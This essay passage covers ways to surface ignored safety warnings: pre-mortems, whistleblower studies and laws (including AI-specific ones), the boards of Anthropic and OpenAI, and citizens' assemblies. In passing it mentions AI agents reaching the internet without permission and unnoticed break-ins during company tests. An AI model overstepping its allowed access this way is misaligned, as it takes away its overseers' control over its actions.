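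These were student groups with made-up problems, but Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers. Groups of three chose between alternatives and could ask for more information. People tend to ask for information that supports the choice they already favour. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. Even so, Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people decided better after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. A parcel company would probably gain more from including a driver who thought the schedules were dangerous on its safety committee than from appointing a devil's advocate.

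The pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, avoids singling out one person as the critic. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure and reads them out in turn. Someone with a private doubt can raise it without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been asked to explain why the project failed.

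Klein wrote in 2007 that, according to earlier research, imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiments behind this claim, by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for an event they were told was certain, and that placing it in the past made little difference. The experiments did not test whether the explanations were correct. In a later study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the study doesn't show that pre-mortems make people doubt bad plans more than good ones.

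Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers run pre-mortems before they release a model. They also want companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them upwards by a route that bypasses managers under pressure to ship. In all three of the disasters they discuss, they point out, people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled without any breach of procedure. A written answer takes little effort, and a manager who had to reply to Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's booster joint would at least have had to give a reason for not changing it.

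### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

An employee whose superiors will not listen can report wrongdoing outside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each to find out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, ahead of industry regulators and the media (13% each), auditors (10%) and the stock market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The true share may be higher, because some employees could have tipped off journalists in secret.

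Of the employees who came forward and whose names became public, 82% alleged that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't."

Money seems to have encouraged people to expose fraud more than legal protection did. Someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can claim 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such claims are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between industries. They found no sign that the protections Congress gave employees in 2002 had an effect, although their data end only two years later.

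Later research suggests that whistleblowers do lose income on average, but less than the horror stories imply. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, traced up to 1,168 people who had sued under the law that pays these rewards. Only 21% of the employees reported no retaliation, and more than a third said they had lost their jobs. Whistleblowers' incomes were about 7% to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues one, five and ten years later, or roughly $6,000 a year. This figure is rough because the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where a person lived. Rank-and-file staff bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers lost little. The expected reward was about $140,000, which on average more than makes up for ten years of lost income.

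An AI researcher may have far more to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Rewards for whistleblowers would also be harder to arrange for systemic harm than for fraud. A government can share the money it recovers from a fraudster, but it recovers nothing when a warning prevents a disaster or when the harm comes from legal conduct.

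### What the law protects

An OpenAI engineer who noticed in late May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission might have wanted to warn the authorities. His legal protection would have depended on his job at the company and where he worked.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff who report a danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who they are. The risk must also be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so a break-in at another AI company would probably not have qualified. The engineer would have had a stronger claim to protection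 if he could report that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework or had made a false statement about its risks, because the law protects any employee who reports those things. It doesn't protect contractors in either case, although AI companies often hire them to look for flaws in their models.

The law requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter. In January, however, only OpenAI was publicly known to be large enough for this requirement to apply. The state can fine a company just $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. An employee who proves that reporting contributed to their dismissal wins unless the developer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to the text on FindLaw.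 This helps employees because motives are hard to prove. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns would probably not have met California's threshold either.

The EU's rules cover many more people. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, explain that an employer must show that any punishment had nothing to do with the report. They wrote before August, when it was unclear whether the protection would extend to risks from models that a company uses only internally. The uncertainty matters because most of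 the break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. The directive also applies only to working relationships that fall under EU law, which excludes most people in San Francisco. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they could still use the EU AI Office's online tool, which accepts anonymous reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models.

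The main US federal proposal would close much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of deaths. It offers whistleblowers no rewards. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, have also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Senate had not begun to debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will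 then control both houses, but the proposal has supporters in both parties and could well be reintroduced.

### Boards that are meant to resist the market

An objection that reaches the top of a company only helps if someone there is in a position to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have given power over their boards to bodies that are supposed to put a mission before profit.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors but gives it no claim on profits. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but a board majority it had chosen presumably could. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

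On paper this gives the trust a majority on the board, but in early October 2026 one of its four seats was empty. The trust's three directors could not outvote the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, because Amodei breaks ties, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For the public listing, Anthropic also gave its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety.

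The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. That could mean Anthropic has never given it cause, that the trust settles disagreements in private, or that it is reluctant to use its power. In February, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, the trust either accepted the change or failed to prevent it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the trust does not have to publish anything and its governing agreement is secret.

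OpenAI's history is more informative, because a board there did use its power. In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had explained themselves badly, and many employees may have preferred Altman. Still, the board's legal right to dismiss him was not enough to make the decision last once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

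Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed all the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them. The foundation's safety and security committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a model, but OpenAI has not announced any case in which it did. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would have had to overrule themselves to restrain the company.

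Both arrangements limit shareholders' influence more than that of the people who work at the company, many of whom also own shares. Their influence can be a strength if they are worried, as when OpenAI's researchers later helped change its position on regulation. If they are not worried, a trust with no money at stake may be able to appoint only directors who are acceptable to the people it is supposed to restrain.

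### Asking people chosen by lot

A city could instead ask its residents how many injuries same-day delivery is worth. In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite a large random sample of people and choose members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Over several days, the members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue, and make recommendations. Citizens' juries are smaller versions. Members usually get a fee for their time, and their careers don't depend on the outcome.

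*Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British juries on AI, each with 18 members and lasting five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go to a rehabilitation programme. The more accurate a system was, the less well it could explain its decisions. Jurors preferred accuracy for the two medical uses. For the other two, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because rejected applicants can learn from explanations and people can use them to find bias. These distinctions are sensible, and a developer who cared only about benchmark scores might not have drawn them. Britain's data protection regulator drew on the juries for its guidance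 on explaining decisions made with AI.

The most common objection is that ordinary people don't know enough. Jurors would be useless at finding a break-in among millions of transcripts. They also depend on witnesses for technical facts, and will probably adopt any mistaken assumption that all the witnesses share. But training a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk people should accept in return for new medicines. A jury could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and the cures and still reasonably want him to slow down.

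The framing of the question is a more serious difficulty. The British jurors voted among three systems in which more accuracy meant less explanation. Some computer scientists deny that this trade-off is usually necessary, and the vote left out the option of using no system. An AI company that organised an assembly could ask how to share the benefits of superintelligence without ever asking whether to build it. Critics should therefore help write the question and choose the witnesses, and the members should be able to call other witnesses and reject the question.

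A lottery can also miss the people who suffer most. If vans have injured 1% of a city's residents, a random panel of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^50). People who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households for its 2020 meetings, and about 6% replied. Standpoint theorists would want drivers and injured pedestrians to be deliberately included. Organisers could reserve places for them or at least call them as witnesses.

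Most citizens' assemblies only advise, and politicians can ignore them. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Ireland, by contrast, held a referendum after an assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters voted to remove it. A company or government that wants people to take an assembly seriously could promise beforehand to adopt its recommendations or to answer each one publicly by a fixed date.

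### Which remedy fits which failure

A protected way to raise warnings with top officials would probably have saved Challenger. It would not have helped with the mortgage managers, who had no warning to give, or with Anthropic's January break-in, which nobody noticed for months. At the Federal Reserve, the few people who understood the crisis were already free to speak up, so legal protection would have added little, but more sincere disagreement on the committee might have helped.

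An assembly is most useful when people already know about a harm and disagree about whether it is acceptable. It might give someone like Pachocki political support for a rule that binds his rivals, but it could not enforce one.

A company whose reporting line receives no calls cannot tell whether its work is safe, its staff are afraid, or nobody has looked. It could find out more by occasionally planting a harmless fault, such as a test environment with an open connection to the internet that leads nowhere, and seeing how long somebody takes to report it.
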